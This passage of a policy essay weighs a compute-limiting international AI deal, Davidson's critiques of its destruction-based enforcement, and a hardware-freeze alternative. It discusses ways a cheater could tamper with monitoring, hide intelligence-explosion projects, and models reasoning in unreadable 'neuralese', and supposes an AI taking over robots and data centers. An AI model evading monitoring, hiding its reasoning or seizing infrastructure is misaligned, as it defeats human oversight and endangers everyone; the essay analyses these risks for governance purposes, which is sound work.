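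How much this matters depends on what would have happened without the deal. Davidson says that if an uncontrolled intelligence explosion were already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it 100 times faster could hardly make things worse. But a shortage of compute might have prevented an explosion, leaving a 10% risk of extinction from other causes. The plan could then create a new danger.

### Whether anyone would destroy the data centers

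MACD is meant to prevent all this, but Davidson doubts it would work in time. A cheater could tamper with the monitoring equipment, begin an explosion in secret, and keep copying its models and methods to another site. Destroying its data centers would then still leave the cheater with a long head start in rebuilding. It could also disable the shutdown mechanism in its chips and fly in troops to defend the data centers. Davidson suggests keeping each country's military away from its own data centers and training AIs everywhere to refuse to look for weaknesses in the monitoring.

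Adding more countries makes the arrangement harder. If Europe caught up, it would presumably put some data centers within America's reach and some within China's. The United States could no longer stop a European project alone and would have to trust China to do its part. China and Europe could also cheat together.

Davidson's greatest concern is that a government might choose not to destroy a cheating rival's data centers even if it could. Fear of retaliation makes nuclear deterrence work, but it would weaken MACD. If the United States cheats and China destroys American data centers, the United States will destroy China's in return, so China can keep its own only by letting the cheating continue.

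If China carried out its threat, the exchange would also leave it weaker relative to the United States. In the plan's 2040, the United States has 35% of the world's compute and China 20%, a ratio of less than two to one. Their cold storage follows the pre-deal shares of 80% and 8%, a ratio of ten to one, so China would be far behind again.

The damage would go well beyond AI. The cheater's chip factories and robots would also have to be destroyed, because it could rebuild quickly if they survived. By then, those factories and robots would make up most of the physical economy. Davidson points out that Nvidia successfully lobbied the American government to lift export controls on its chips, and the pressure against destroying most of the economy would be far greater.

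China would still have a reason to act if it believed an American intelligence explosion would probably end in AI taking over. Davidson accepts this, but the belief would have to last a decade, through changes of leadership. As a remedy, he suggests handing the decision to highly reliable AI systems, which would bomb the data centers without human approval if they detected a violation. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could destroy most of the economy before anyone could check it.

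*AI 2040: Is It Actually a Deal?* objects that a government could also use its power over the other side's data centers for ordinary political ends. If China depended less on AI chips than the United States did, it might gain from destroying both countries' compute even if nobody had cheated. The essay also criticizes the plan for describing the standoff in detail, with almost no detail on how the two governments would make decisions together. They would need a way to do this well before any crisis, because they have to agree on when to raise the ceiling and which algorithms to ban.

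### Limiting hardware instead

Davidson's alternative is to ban the construction of new chips and chip factories and let capability rise slowly through better software. If someone broke that deal, they would have only today's hardware, so an intelligence explosion would be slower and governments would have more time to stop it.

The main drawback is that software progress may be harder to make safe. Developers with plenty of compute can run very large models that write out their reasoning in readable words, but if compute were limited, they would have more reason to use smaller models that reason in "neuralese", internal numbers that nobody can read. Davidson calls this a big deal, but expects that people will eventually have to learn to control such models.

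The other drawback is that better algorithms could leak, which would help hidden projects. This is why the AI Futures Project chose hardware. Davidson would protect the algorithms with better security, design them to run badly on the chips that hidden projects have, and favor methods that work only at large scale.

An algorithm's advantage can grow with scale. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, for example, grew about 2.4x with every tenfold increase in compute. A hidden project with 500,000 H100e would have 400 times less compute than the 200 million H100e in the open, so it would get only about a tenth of the advantage from a method that scaled the same way. That would handicap a project racing the frontier much more than one that only needs a fixed capability.

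Davidson leans toward starting with software because governments could change their minds later. If neuralese proved impossible to control, they could start building chips again. Reversing course under Plan A would mean destroying very valuable data centers, which people would resist. But Davidson's argument leaves out that algorithms can't be taken back either. If governments let software advance for five years and then found that hidden projects had copied everything, destroying chips at the declared sites wouldn't undo the damage. Starting with software lets governments decide later how many chips to build, but it gives up some control over what a hidden project can do with the chips it has.

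A contributor to the AI Futures Project's plan prefers an alternative called "Plan A*", which lets algorithms improve but slows them by heavily restricting the supply of compute. The contributor thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many possible futures. A co-author of the plan replied that Plan A* was among about five plans that could compete with their own. The project's *Plan A: Suggestions for Further Work* says that such a version would be easier to enforce, and that the team remains substantially uncertain about its estimates of hidden projects.

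Some readers would go further and dismantle the factories that make advanced chips and the machines that equip them. One reader estimates that rebuilding them and training leading AIs again would take 10 to 20 years. An author answered that this plan might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a hidden project would matter more in a world with few chips. After ten years in secret, a project with 100,000 chips might have improved its algorithms 10-fold or 100-fold and be close to automating AI research, with no stronger declared AI to oppose it.

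The reader wasn't persuaded. Espionage would probably uncover the project, and even a very capable AI would have to build robots and weapons where others could see them. Under Plan A, by contrast, the AI could try to take over existing robots and data centers.

### If somebody finds a much better algorithm

Suppose researchers suddenly discover a far more efficient way to train AI. The declared projects follow the rules and don't use it, but a hidden project with 500,000 H100e does. The table shows the efficiency gain the hidden project would need to match all the declared compute. It assumes the alternative design holds the world's compute at 200 million H100e.

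| Year | Declared compute under Plan A | Gain needed | Declared compute if hardware is frozen | Gain needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the deal | 200 million H100e | 400x | 200 million H100e | 400x |
| 2033 | 20 billion | 40,000x | 200 million | 400x |
| 2040 | 2 trillion | 4 million x | 200 million | 400x |

Plan A is therefore much safer against a single breakthrough in a hidden project if the breakthrough comes after the hardware has grown. In its first year or two, it offers little more protection than the alternative. If the declared projects also use the new method, the gap stays the same under either design.

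Many banned algorithms together could help the hidden project as much as one breakthrough. If algorithms improved at half the usual pace, or about 1.7x a year, for ten years and the Consortium banned every improvement, the hidden project would gain about 240x and remain far behind. At 3x a year, it would gain 59,000x, which would shrink the declared projects' advantage in 2040 from a factor of 4 million to about 70. At 10x a year, it would overtake them within six years. These are worst cases, because the Consortium would surely approve some of the improvements, but they show how much the plan depends on research slowing down.

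The comparison reverses if the cheater is a declared project. A breakthrough under Plan A would immediately work on up to 10,000 times more chips than under a hardware freeze, and by the project's own rule the resulting explosion would be about 600 times faster. One commenter on the plan makes the related point that holding algorithms back leaves more easy discoveries for somebody to find.

Plan A therefore suits a government that trusts MACD and worries mostly about secret sites. A government should prefer the freeze if it doubts that its rival would ever destroy the data centers, because the declared chips are then the greater danger.

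Neither design works if AI stops needing much compute. Alexander accepts that once university-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, a deal between countries that don't trust each other becomes impossible, because anyone could hide a few supercomputers. He wants the plan to achieve its purpose before that point, which he thinks is a few decades away at most. The plan currently treats AI's need for compute as a background assumption, and another commenter proposes making it the main tripwire instead. Inspectors could take last year's best declared model and measure how few chips would now reproduce it, though they would test only the methods they knew about.
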